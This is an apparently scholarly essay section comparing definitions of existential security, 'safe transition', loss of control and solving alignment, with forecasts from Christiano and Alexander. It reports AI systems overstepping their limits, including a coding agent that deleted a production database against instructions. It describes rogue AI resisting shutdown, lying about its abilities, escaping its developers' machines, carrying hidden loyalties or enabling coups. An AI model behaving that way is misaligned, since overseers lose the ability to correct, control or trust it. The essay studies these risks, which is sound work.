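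Estimates for the distant future therefore depend on models. Sepulveda-Jimenez compared several models of the chance that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, fitting them to forecasts by experts and others of extinction by 2100. The median estimates ranged from about 1%, in a model where alignment has succeeded, to about 49%. Nearly all of that spread came from the assumed shape of the hazard over time rather than from the data. If the hazards were constant, these estimates would imply risks of about 0.1% and 6.5% per century, the first well below the level Ord calls a start and the second far above it.

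Existential security also fails the clarity test, because it is a probability rather than an outcome. The clairvoyant knows whether a catastrophe will happen, but a planet that survived a 50% risk could have exactly the same history as one that survived a 1% risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction, which is an outcome, from its probability, which expresses uncertainty about which outcome will occur. Inspectors could check whether smallpox had been eradicated, but people who agree on every observable fact can still assign different probabilities to an existential catastrophe.

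### Whether risk can fall that far

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts there is good reason to believe the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level. His paper *High risk, low reward* shows that the value of reducing existential risk depends heavily on how soon the drop comes and how low the risk falls. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period, and someone cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%. If the period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1% per century, the cut is worth 16 times as much as a century of human life. If the period lasts 20 centuries, the cut is worth 0.4 times as much, because humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving that long.

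Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a drop. One is growing wisdom, which the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped for and Ord describes in terms of virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that several countries contain at least 5% of the world's people. A united humanity would therefore have at most twenty times as many people to protect as one of those countries, so its reasons for reducing risk would be at most twenty times as strong. This seems to me the weakest of his replies, because rivalry between countries may cause much of the danger. If so, unity would remove a cause of risk as well as strengthen the motive to reduce it.

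Settling other planets is another reason, and Ord's reply to it is more convincing. Settlements would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but he puts all natural risk this century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with one in six for total risk. A colony on Mars would probably not be much of an obstacle to a hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but they are many millennia away.

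The remaining reason is wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a planner who decides how much of a society's technological capacity to use. Using more raises both consumption and the hazard. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. As an illustration, suppose the hazard is proportional to the level of technology and to the square of the share in use. If technology improves sixteenfold and the planner cuts the share to an eighth of its old level, consumption doubles while the hazard falls to a quarter of what it was. If the planner had left the share alone, the hazard would have risen sixteenfold. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, the hazard falls so fast that its total over all future time is finite, and humanity may survive indefinitely.

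Thorstad criticised an earlier version of this model for treating consumption as the main source of risk, whereas people who worry about AI and engineered pathogens blame technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that the current version, where technology itself raises the hazard, withstands the criticism. But Thorstad also objected that real societies don't allocate resources optimally, since every country would rather let others pay for safety. The new model still has a single planner, so it shows that a society could bring the risk close to zero, but not that competing governments would.

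Thorstad's paper sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils, on the grounds that it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large gap for planning around AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, argues that superintelligence is a single trial, not a danger that recurs every century. Either nobody can build it, or people survive its arrival, or they don't. The risk would then use up part of Ord's budget only once. That holds only if the transition happens once. If many developers build superintelligent systems over several decades, and any of them could escape control, each system adds to the total risk.

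A benign superintelligence might also reduce other risks. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *time of perils* includes Carl Shulman's reasons for optimism. He suggests that aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI, and that AI police could enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* accepts Thorstad's point that suppressing the other risks temporarily would not be enough. The safeguard would therefore have to be permanent, but an authority that nobody can ever remove could also make a dystopia permanent.

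### Whether risk from AI is the right scope

Convergence Analysis admits that reducing existential risk from AI is an imperfect proxy for reducing existential risk in general. Advanced AI might help people deal with nuclear, biological and climate risks, so if two strategies reduced AI risk equally, it would prefer the one that brought the benefits of AI sooner. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) likewise describes rapid AI progress as both the greatest driver of existential risk and a means of reducing it, for example through AI that helps rival groups negotiate.

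The choice of scope can change which strategy looks better even when one strategy has a lower AI risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building superintelligence now carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and that success would end every other existential risk. Waiting two centuries would lower the 5% to 3%, but the other risks would continue, totaling 1% per century. If a planner counts only AI risk, waiting looks clearly better. If the planner counts all existential risks, the chance of survival is 95% for building now and 99% × 99% × 97%, or about 95.1%, for waiting, so the two strategies are almost equal. If the other risks were 2% per century, waiting would be worse.

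These results assume that success would end all other risks, which favors building now. If success ended none of them, waiting would not add to those risks, and the answer based on AI risk alone would be correct. Considering only AI risk is easier, and an AI regulator can hardly take responsibility for asteroids. But a backcast with that scope leaves out how a delay would raise or lower other risks.

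### Who gets to say that humanity is secure

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the idea of security itself. They directly criticise Sears (2020), whose *Existential Security* uses the term for a new framework of security policy rather than a low level of risk. Sears wants policy to protect humankind as a whole, because putting national security first could make the threats worse. His framework borrows from securitisation theory, which is used in international relations to explain how describing something as a threat to survival can justify exceptional measures.

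Hobson and Corry point out that people have often used "humanity" to exclude others, and that speaking of one humanity can hide that some groups create the dangers while others are more exposed to them. They also distinguish threats, which are direct and looming, from risks, which are conditions that make some future harm possible. Guarding against risks therefore has no obvious stopping point. They fear that a "global security elite" would decide what humanity needs, within the existing international hierarchy. Their main example is a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on dangerous technologies, whose reasoning they think leads to surveillance of the whole planet and pre-emptive policing.

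Someone who accepts Ord's definition can reply that it sets a level of risk and doesn't authorize emergency powers. They can add that a permanent oppressive regime would itself be an existential catastrophe, so a planner can't count a lasting world tyranny as success. But this reply doesn't cover a tyranny that lasts 200 years, or a lasting order that is unfair to many people but not bad enough to count as a dystopia.

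The objection is stronger because the risk is hard to measure. If nobody can observe whether the risk is low, whoever controls the accepted model also decides when the emergency is over. The smallpox campaign reduced a similar conflict of interest by choosing assessors from countries that would suffer if a certificate were wrong. A comparable rule for AI might exclude assessors who come from the companies and governments that build the systems, or from any body that would lose its powers once the danger had passed. Neither Ord's definition nor the one from Convergence Analysis includes such a rule.

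### The empty parts and the milestones

| Part | Ord | Convergence Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Low risk of extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia | Negligible existential risk from AI, with options kept open |
| Threshold | "Low", with no number | Expected time to failure of several hundreds or thousands of years |
| Scope | All humanity, every source of risk | All humanity, AI only |
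| Duration | The entire future | Indefinitely, or long enough to plan |
| Evidence | None stated | None stated |
| Judge | None stated | None stated |

Without a threshold, Ord's definition gives a direction but no timetable. If the risk is now one in six per century and stays there, a total risk budget of 10% would run out in about 58 years. People could stay within that budget if they started today and steadily halved the risk per century every 40 years. With a budget of 50%, each halving could take about 260 years. Both schedules depend on the one-in-six figure, which is Ord's own judgement.

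One milestone is the same whatever the number. If present risk is anywhere near Ord's estimate, it has to fall a long way, and the risk in later centuries has to be far lower still. Work that only gets humanity through the next few decades cannot achieve this. Lasting institutions may not be a milestone, because Ord mentions that technology might reach a ceiling, after which no new dangers would appear and the risk could fall without much further effort. No particular treaty, institution or AI system is on every pathway.

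The AI version has even fewer milestones. AI risk has to become negligible by some unstated date and stay negligible until people have finished planning, without anyone locking in a bad future in the meantime. A planner who wants a milestone to check in the next ten years has to choose a substitute, such as an independent body with the power to stop a dangerous training run, and use evidence from outside the definition to argue that it lowers the risk.

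## Safe transition as a target

The phrase "safe transition" has no agreed definition, though "transition" usually means the passage from today's world to one with AI systems far more capable than people. A planner who uses it as a target has to specify what the world must be safe from and when the transition is over, even though a transition, being an event, sounds easier to check than a level of risk.

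### Safe from what

Even the field of AI safety has no settled account of what "safe" covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe three conceptions of the field. On the Safety Conception, research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophes that future systems might cause. The Engineering Conception makes it a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards, estimates how likely they are and manages them. People often mix these conceptions. Wikipedia's entry on AI safety, for example, begins with accidents, misuse and other harms, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks.

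Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the Safety Conception, partly because it lets people judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits. It may define a field well, but it makes a poor end state because researchers can reduce harm without saying how much is acceptable. A planner who aimed for a transition with no harm from AI would already have failed, and one who aimed for "little harm" would need a threshold. The Engineering Conception provides a procedure but doesn't specify an end state.

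Planners therefore tend to start from catastrophes, but these differ too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates extinction and irreversible collapse from permanent disempowerment, where people lose all meaningful influence over the future, possibly while living in comfort. Most uses of "safe transition" fit one of four readings:

- **Survival:** AI does not cause human extinction.
- **Control:** people do not lose control of AI.
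- **Shared power:** people do not lose control of AI, and no small group uses it to seize power.
- **Potential:** nothing permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Controlling AI does not guarantee survival, since someone could use an obedient system to design a deadly pathogen. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence confers, including easier access to dangerous technologies, rather than the possibility of a system going rogue.

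### What counts as losing control

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares definitions of "loss of control" from laws, expert reports and research. Its examples include the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a RAND report, and two documents by international groups of experts, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus.

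| Definition | What has to happen | Can people still recover control? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Possibly |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A system disobeys instructions, breaks its operators' rules, pursues other goals or resists shutdown, among other things | Possibly |
| RAND | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results | Not stated |
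| International AI Safety Report | One or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control | No clear path |
| Singapore Consensus | Advanced systems operate outside human control | No clear path |

Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its users told it to change nothing. Under the EU Code this is arguably a loss of control, since the users could not reliably direct the system. Under the International AI Safety Report it is not, because regaining control was simple. Someone who adopted the EU Code's broader definition would have to conclude that the transition had already gone wrong.

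To make the term "loss of control" more usable, Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily and that costs less than about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can stop it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. Four of those 12 ended in extinction.

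A planner who wants to avoid only strict loss of control is therefore aiming at something close to survival. A planner who also wants to avoid bounded loss of control would have to count a single $2 billion accident as failure, even if everything went well afterwards.

The scale would also assign no cost to a world where people grew steadily richer while losing their influence. Stix and colleagues use economic cost to represent both how severe a loss of control is and how long it persists, and they enter the same estimate for both. They leave disempowerment out of their report because they consider it too uncertain, but it is one of the cases on which the readings differ most.

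### Six hard cases

To test the readings, we define "loss of control" throughout as AI systems dominating against human intentions in a way that people cannot correct. This is closest to the definition in the International AI Safety Report. In each case, we assume that nothing else goes wrong.

| Case | Survival | Control | Shared power | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company commands an obedient superintelligence | Safe | Safe | Depends on whether anyone can overrule the company | Depends on what the company does |
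| A small group carries out a coup with AI | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Depends on whether its rule can end |
| People slowly lose influence, without any rebellion by AI | Safe at first | Disputed | Disputed | Unsafe once irreversible |
| Pervasive surveillance enforces a permanent ban on powerful AI | Safe | Safe | Depends on who runs the surveillance | Disputed |
| People voluntarily hand over to AI successors | Depends on whether humans die out | Safe | Depends on who decided | Disputed |
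| Things turn out well by luck, and nobody ever checked alignment | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The survival and control readings give a definite answer in nearly every case, almost always "safe". The other two match more people's idea of a good outcome, but in most cases their answer depends on details the case doesn't specify. Adding "no seizure of power by a few people" requires defining "few" and "seizure", and "permanent" raises other problems.

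### Taking power with obedient AI

A company that commands an obedient superintelligence but still obeys courts and legislatures has not yet seized power, so the transition meets the requirement that power stay shared. But if the company's systems could defeat any attempt to enforce a ruling, its managers could stop complying at any time. A planner has to decide whether "seizure" means using such power or merely having it. If having it is enough, the plan needs a milestone well before superintelligence arrives, at which no single organisation can command the most capable systems alone.

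*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how someone might use AI to seize a country. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that established governments have the same need, since even totalitarian states rely on people to staff their security forces. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs their cooperation.

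Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that person. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that armies and governments then adopt. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, weapons development or hacking.

None of these routes to a coup needs a rebellious AI, so a coup can meet the requirement that humans keep control of AI. The systems do what the plotters intend, and the plotters can still switch them off. A secret loyalty is less clear, because the army that operates the system has lost control of it. This is a loss of control under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, since the system disobeys its operators, but not under the International AI Safety Report's, since somebody still controls the system. A coup could also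 cause a loss of control under both definitions, because plotters working in secret would have to entrust weapons to systems they had little opportunity to test.

On the potential reading, the verdict depends on how long the regime lasts. A commenter on Young's (2023) *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* argued that even rule by a dictator whom technology has made immortal need not be irreversible, because the ruler's character might change over thousands of years, and that forecasts should have a separate category for very long dystopias that eventually end. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander suggests that most successful coups of this kind would probably turn out fine, because a ruler with total security in a world of plenty would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and settlers around other stars would be out of the ruler's reach.

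Both arguments depend heavily on one person's psychology. A ruler who needs nobody's cooperation has less reason to fear the population, but also less reason to consider its interests. Even if the commenter is right, the potential reading probably also needs a limit on long but temporary tyrannies, because it counts only permanent losses.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

Kulveit and colleagues call the slow version "gradual disempowerment". They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms have to offer what people want because people have money to spend, which they earn mainly by doing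 work that firms need.

If AI becomes a better substitute for most human work, this second kind of influence weakens. A firm that keeps people in charge of decisions loses business to one that doesn't, so firms delegate more decisions to AI. Workers' share of income falls, and with it their influence as consumers. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. If AI also runs the police and the army, protest becomes much less effective.

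Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed the AI companies and shared out the proceeds, the problem would move from the economy to the state. Citizens who live on state payments have less leverage over the government, and the government has more over them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment in both the economy and the state. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich, healthy and safe, and elections may continue, but human choices have less and less effect on what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain land, energy or food because AI-run activities outbid them, or they lose basic freedoms. People living through relative disempowerment may not see it as a failure.

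The verdict on survival is "safe at first" because Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in extinction. Whether humans lose control depends on the definition, since each system may do exactly what its owner asks. They keep control if losing it means that a model disobeys its users, but not if it means that systems operate outside anyone's control, since no government or company could reverse the overall trend. Aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not prevent this outcome, so someone who aims only for models that obey their users could reach every milestone and still end up there.

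*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that delegation on its own is not disempowerment. People keep their influence, however much work they hand over, if they can still make binding decisions, replace the systems and revise the arrangement. Losing that influence becomes existential only when they have no realistic way to regain it. A planner can therefore check whether people would keep these powers or could recover them, although a right that nobody has used for thirty years may turn out not to work.

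*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this type, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A society whose consumers had no income and whose institutions were failing might also stop building data centres. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that AI-run firms would buy from one another. No economy has gone through this, so the evidence comes mainly from analogies such as the oil states, which still rely on human soldiers and officials.

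Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the process as it happens by tracking labour's and AI's shares of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and the proportion of popular culture that people create. Planners could monitor all of these, but nobody has established the level at which any of them becomes dangerous.

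### Bans, handovers and luck

A permanent ban on powerful AI meets the survival and control criteria because the systems that might kill or displace people never exist. Whether it meets the shared power criterion depends on who runs the surveillance that enforces it. Several states that watch one another and answer to their own courts might meet it, but a single agency that nobody can dismiss would not. If that agency used AI to analyse what it collects, it would need few staff, so few people would be in a position to object.

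People disagree about how a permanent ban would affect humanity's potential because they disagree about what humanity would lose. Someone who thinks superintelligence is necessary for most of what humanity could achieve may count a ban as a catastrophe even if everyone lives well under it, while someone who thinks people can flourish without it will be more concerned about the surveillance. It is also unclear whether a ban counts as a transition. Each of the four readings lists things to avoid, so a world that never builds the technology can satisfy them. A planner who wants the benefits of advanced AI has to include them in the end state.

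In a voluntary handover, people decide that AI systems should direct civilisation from then on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines extinction as the disappearance of every member of *Homo sapiens*, even if people choose to die out, so whether the handover meets the survival condition depends on whether humans continue alongside their successors. The handover meets the control condition because the AI systems do not become dominant against human intentions, though that could change if later generations wanted their authority back and could not get it. Whether it meets the shared-power condition depends on who decided. If the leaders of two governments and three companies agreed to the handover on everyone's behalf, most people would have lost power in much the same way as in a coup.

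Whether the handover destroys humanity's potential depends on whether the successors' achievements count as humanity's. Some people regard AI successors as descendants, and others would consider their rule the end of the human story. This disagreement is about values, so more precise wording cannot settle it. A planner can postpone the question by requiring that any handover be reversible until people have decided.

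All four readings count a transition as safe even if the good outcome comes about by luck, because they describe what happens and not what people knew beforehand. The route to a safe outcome can still be reckless, as when a person crosses a motorway blindfolded and arrives unhurt. Verified alignment is therefore not a strict milestone on any of the four readings, since at least one pathway reaches a safe outcome without it.

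Planners who think verification is essential have to include it in the end state. They could require, for example, that independent assessors had examined the evidence before anyone deployed a system capable of taking over. "Safe" would then describe how people got through the transition as well as how it ended. Planners would also have something to work on now, because suitable methods and assessors would have to exist before such a system does.

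### The forecast depends on the reading

"Doom", the usual word for the opposite of a safe transition, is no clearer. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who estimate the probability of doom mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

Surveys often combine outcomes in a single question. In 2023, researchers asked AI experts for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer from 1,321 respondents was 5% and the mean 16.2%. These numbers don't show how much of the probability respondents assigned to extinction. It is also unclear whether a worldwide dictatorship counts, because a human would still be in power.

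*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 241 models the same question and also asked for the most likely cause. Almost all the models chose loss of control. Their answers presumably reflect what people have written about the subject and are weak evidence about the risk itself, but they suggest that many readers would take the combined question to be mostly about control.

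Young's post reproduces separate estimates that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete, at 20%. Of this, 11% came from a takeover and 9% from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years at 46%. This included the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and another 15% for mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

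| Reading | Chance of failure implied by Christiano's 2023 figures |
|---|---|
| Survival | At most 20% within ten years |
| Control | 22% |
| Shared power | At least 22%, with no separate figure for coups |
| Potential | 46% |

The survival figure is an upper limit because "most humans" means more than half, so some could survive. The 46% gives no upper limit for the shared-power figure, because a coup that eventually fails would not be irreversible and might not be counted in it. With these numbers, the chance of a safe transition is 78% for someone who cares only about control and 54% for someone who cares about humanity's potential, so the two could disagree about whether the odds are tolerable even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

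Christiano called his numbers best guesses and said he might give 33% one day and 66% another. The differences between the rows may be more informative than the values. More than half of the probability in the last row comes from outcomes other than AI takeover, so a plan aimed only at preventing takeover would not address most of the risk he described.

Alexander's *My AI Opinions* is newer and also separates outcomes. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems beyond a "point of no return" will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he gives a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way, such as a regime with abhorrent values, a bioweapon or a nuclear war. Thirty percent of the remaining 80% is 24%, so the total chance of either outcome is 44%.

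Alexander's total of 44% is close to Christiano's 46%, but partly by coincidence. Alexander's estimate is conditional on AI reaching the point of no return, whereas Christiano's covers the ten years after powerful AI is built. Alexander's 20% also concerns what AI systems want, and his further 24% includes some outcomes in which everyone dies, so neither number is his probability of extinction. In both forecasts, more than half of the danger lies outside the scenario people usually imagine, in which AI systems turn on humanity.

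### When the transition is over

A calendar date is the simplest way to define the end and would pass the clarity test, but a target such as "no loss of control by 2040" could succeed merely because nobody had built dangerous systems by then. Alexander's forecasts show how much the timing could vary. He gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He gives a 50% chance that the point of no return comes less than ten years after that, and a 25% chance that it takes fifty years or more. In the scenario he considers most likely, the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s, so an assessment in 2040 could fall in the middle of the most dangerous period.

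Counting from an event solves part of this problem. Christiano's ten years begin when AI makes human labour obsolete, whenever that is. The length of the period still affects the result. He gives a 7% chance to a takeover that happens after the systems humans built have behaved acceptably. If the transition ended once those systems had proved safe, the chance of failure on the control reading would be 15% instead of 22%.

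Another option is to define the end of the transition as the point when AI reaches some level of ability, such as superintelligence. That point is closer to the start of the danger than to its end. Alexander gives even odds that ten years or more would pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge work and AI actually doing half of it. Most of the changes Kulveit and colleagues describe would happen during or after that period, as institutions came to depend on the systems.

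Alexander's point of no return is a more serious candidate. He defines it as the point after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, whether because it could do so immediately or because it controlled so much of the economy or government that people could no longer coordinate against it. After that point, survival depends on what the AI systems want, and humans can no longer correct them. A planner could therefore require certain conditions to be met beforehand, such as strong evidence about what those systems want.

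It has weaknesses as an end marker. It describes what would happen if an AI tried something, so people might pass it without noticing. It also concerns only elimination by AI, so it leaves out a coup, which could come earlier, and gradual disempowerment, which could continue long afterwards. By this marker, the transition would never end under a successful ban.

Stix and colleagues doubt that the transition will end. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, and they think nobody can rule out malfunctions even if alignment is solved. They advise holding this state in "perennial suspension" through monitoring, limits on what systems may do, and emergency plans. In the boat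 metaphor of Heitzig and colleagues, this is a backwater, where the crew can never stop rowing. If Stix and colleagues are right, a planner should replace "the transition is over" with a condition that institutions check repeatedly, and should budget for the checks indefinitely.

A planner who wants the transition to have a definite end could copy the smallpox campaign and combine an event, a waiting period and active surveillance. On the shared-power reading, for example, the waiting period could begin when AI does most of the work in the economy, the army and the civil service. The transition would be over if, during the next ten years, voters removed at least one government, courts overruled the organisations that command the most capable systems, and those organisations complied. Assessors could check these conditions, which test whether people still have influence when nobody needs their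 labour.

The ten-year waiting period is invented. Smallpox campaigners could check theirs against real outbreaks, but nobody has comparable records for a society run largely by AI, so a planner cannot know whether ten years would be too short. On the potential reading, no waiting period could prove success, because a permanent loss may take centuries to show.

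## Aligned superintelligence as a target

"Aligned superintelligence" specifies something to build, though a planner could instead define a safe transition entirely by what must not happen. Writers disagree about how capable the system has to be and whom it should be aligned with. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), an essay by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, breaks the goal into conditions that a planner can examine one at a time.

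### Four conditions for solving the problem

On Carlsmith's definition, people have solved the alignment problem when they have achieved four things:

- Safety: they have avoided a loss of control.
- Benefits: some of them have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI.
- Creation: they have built superintelligent AI agents, meaning systems that make and carry out plans, partly in pursuit of fairly long-term goals.
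- Elicitation: they have become able to draw out these agents' main beneficial abilities safely.

An AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities or escaping from the computers where its developers run it. People could lose control even if rogue systems don't cooperate with each other. Humans came to dominate other species without any one group organising it, and Carlsmith thinks AI systems with different aims could come to dominate humans in the same way, but much faster.

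Aligned superintelligence is safe only in the narrow sense that it does what its designers intend. If a doomsday cult built an AI to destroy the world and the AI obeyed, everyone could die even though the AI had not gone rogue and alignment had not failed.

The Benefits condition requires only access, so it holds even if some people could cure cancer with superintelligent AI and choose not to. It also holds if a totalitarian government has the access and uses it mainly for bad purposes.

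Elicitation means getting the performance an agent would give if it were trying its best to do the task in the desired way. The definition leaves open why the agent performs. In an earlier version of the essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, Carlsmith accepts that developers could meet the definition by controlling superintelligences that do not share their values. He worries that AI systems may have interests that matter morally, in which case controlling them this way could be seriously wrong. He mostly postpones that question, so the definition does not rule out an end state that later generations would look back on with horror.

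### Succeeding without solving the problem

For Carlsmith, failing on the alignment problem means failing on Safety. One way not to fail is to avoid the problem, which happens if nobody builds superintelligent agents. Another is to handle it, which happens if somebody builds such agents but cannot safely draw out their main abilities, perhaps because the agents are safe only for mathematical research or in a very restricted environment. Any outcome with both Safety and Benefits is a "victory", and one with Safety alone is a "costly non-failure".

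| Outcome | Superintelligent agents exist | People can safely use their main abilities | People have access to the main benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided, costly non-failure | No | Does not apply | No |
| Avoided, victory | No | Does not apply | Yes, from other sources |
| Handled, costly non-failure | Yes | No | No |
| Handled, victory | Yes | No | Yes, partly from other sources |
| Solved (always a victory) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

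The present world belongs in the first row. A planner who aimed only to avoid failure would already have reached the end state, and would need to specify how long it must last. Carlsmith points out that such a world will eventually either handle the problem or fail, unless it stops anyone from ever building superintelligent agents.

Victory without superintelligent agents is possible because other sources could supply much of the same help. Carlsmith's list includes AI that does not act as an agent, narrow AI, fast AI that is only somewhat better than people, and enhanced human brains. How much people would give up by relying on these depends on what slows progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that curing a disease takes two years of thinking and eight years of clinical trials. Fast AI of roughly human ability might cut the thinking to two months and a superintelligence might cut it to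 a day, but patients would wait just over eight years either way. The superintelligence would have a larger advantage if it also found a way to learn more from shorter trials.

Solving the problem is therefore a narrower target than victory, and Carlsmith does not claim that it is a better one. He concentrates on it because he thinks developers may well build superintelligent agents quite soon, even if it would be preferable not to. That forecast is a sensible reason to prepare, but a planner who copies the definition into a backcast copies the forecast too. Building superintelligence then becomes a required step, much as the road agency's forecast of traffic became a reason to build roads. For a planner who aims at victory, building it is one option among several.

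### The stricter standards

Carlsmith sets aside five standards that people sometimes mean by "solving alignment." Each would make a different part of the end state more demanding.

| Standard | What it requires | Part it tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | Developers can safely go on to the most powerful agents that anyone could ever build | Threshold |
| Fully competitive safety | They can do this while keeping pace with extremely incautious rivals | Threshold and scope |
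| Permanent safety | People are secure against loss of control forever | Duration |
| Near-term safety | No loss of control happens in, say, the first few decades after the first superintelligences | Duration |
| Complete alignment | The systems fully share the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection | Condition |

He leaves the problem of safety at all scales to the first superintelligences, which he expects to do nearly all the work on their successors. If they tried their hardest and reported that they could find no safe way to go further, people working alone would not have found one either. This argument is persuasive only if the report is honest, and his definition does assume that some of the systems would choose to help people design the next generation safely. So the first superintelligences must already have one difficult property, honesty about their successors.

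Competitiveness depends on the "alignment tax", the extra time and money that safety requires. Safety is fully competitive only if the tax is extremely low. Carlsmith asks only that it be low enough to avoid loss of control given the actual rivals. A technique that is good enough with two cautious developers could therefore be inadequate with ten hurried ones. Carlsmith adds that reckless developers also have reasons to fear losing control, so better information or shared safety techniques might make them more careful.

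Aiming for permanent safety seems to Carlsmith like an attempt to control the future too tightly. One traditional argument holds that complete alignment is necessary because nobody could contain or correct a superintelligence with long-term goals, and because even slightly wrong goals would lead to a future of almost no value. Carlsmith takes neither claim for granted. He thinks limits on what a system can do, firm rules such as not lying, and the ability to shut the system down can all contribute to safety. He also notes that people who accept the argument generally recommend starting with something more modest than complete alignment.

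### Solved, with disaster close behind

Carlsmith's definition does not include even near-term safety, which is much weaker than permanent safety. One developer may solve the problem too late to prevent a loss of control. A rogue AI may already be loose, the developer may have too little power compared with less careful rivals, or its method may be too slow for an ongoing race.

Suppose that five developers each build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 90% chance of learning to use it safely. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.999%, but the chance that all five do is 59%. Some failures would be harmless, since a developer might keep its system locked up. Still, a plan that ends with the first success would almost always reach its end state, and in about 41% of cases at least one other developer would have a superintelligence it could not safely use.

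Carlsmith's definition of "solved" has a condition and a threshold but no duration, and its scope can be as small as one developer. A backcast that ends there can include pathways that lead to catastrophe a month later. Carlsmith acknowledges this and describes safe, superintelligent help as an intermediate goal, valuable mainly because it could help people design safer successors, deal with incautious developers, improve cooperation between governments, and make wiser decisions. He leaves stability out of the definition partly to keep his subject technical, and partly because some ways of achieving it, such as a lot of top-down control, frighten him.

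A planner who wants the backcast to end in a safe state has to add a period to the target, for instance thirty years without a loss of control. This adds milestones that no laboratory can reach by improving its own system. Rivals have to adopt adequate safety techniques, be too weak to cause a loss of control, or stop development. The planner also has to say who may use the superintelligence, because a developer who had solved alignment could use the system to carry out a coup.

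### Trying to do what people want

Paul Christiano uses a simpler standard. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he calls an AI "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do.

Intent alignment is a standard for what a system is trying to do, so honest mistakes do not count against it. A medical AI that tries to cure a patient but chooses the wrong drug is intent aligned. So is an AI that tries to build a safe successor but builds a dangerous one. Christiano accepts that this standard leaves a lot out. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he says that his 10% estimate of risk covers only cases where people try to build an AI that does what they want and it turns out not even to be trying, which excludes most of the things people normally worry about.

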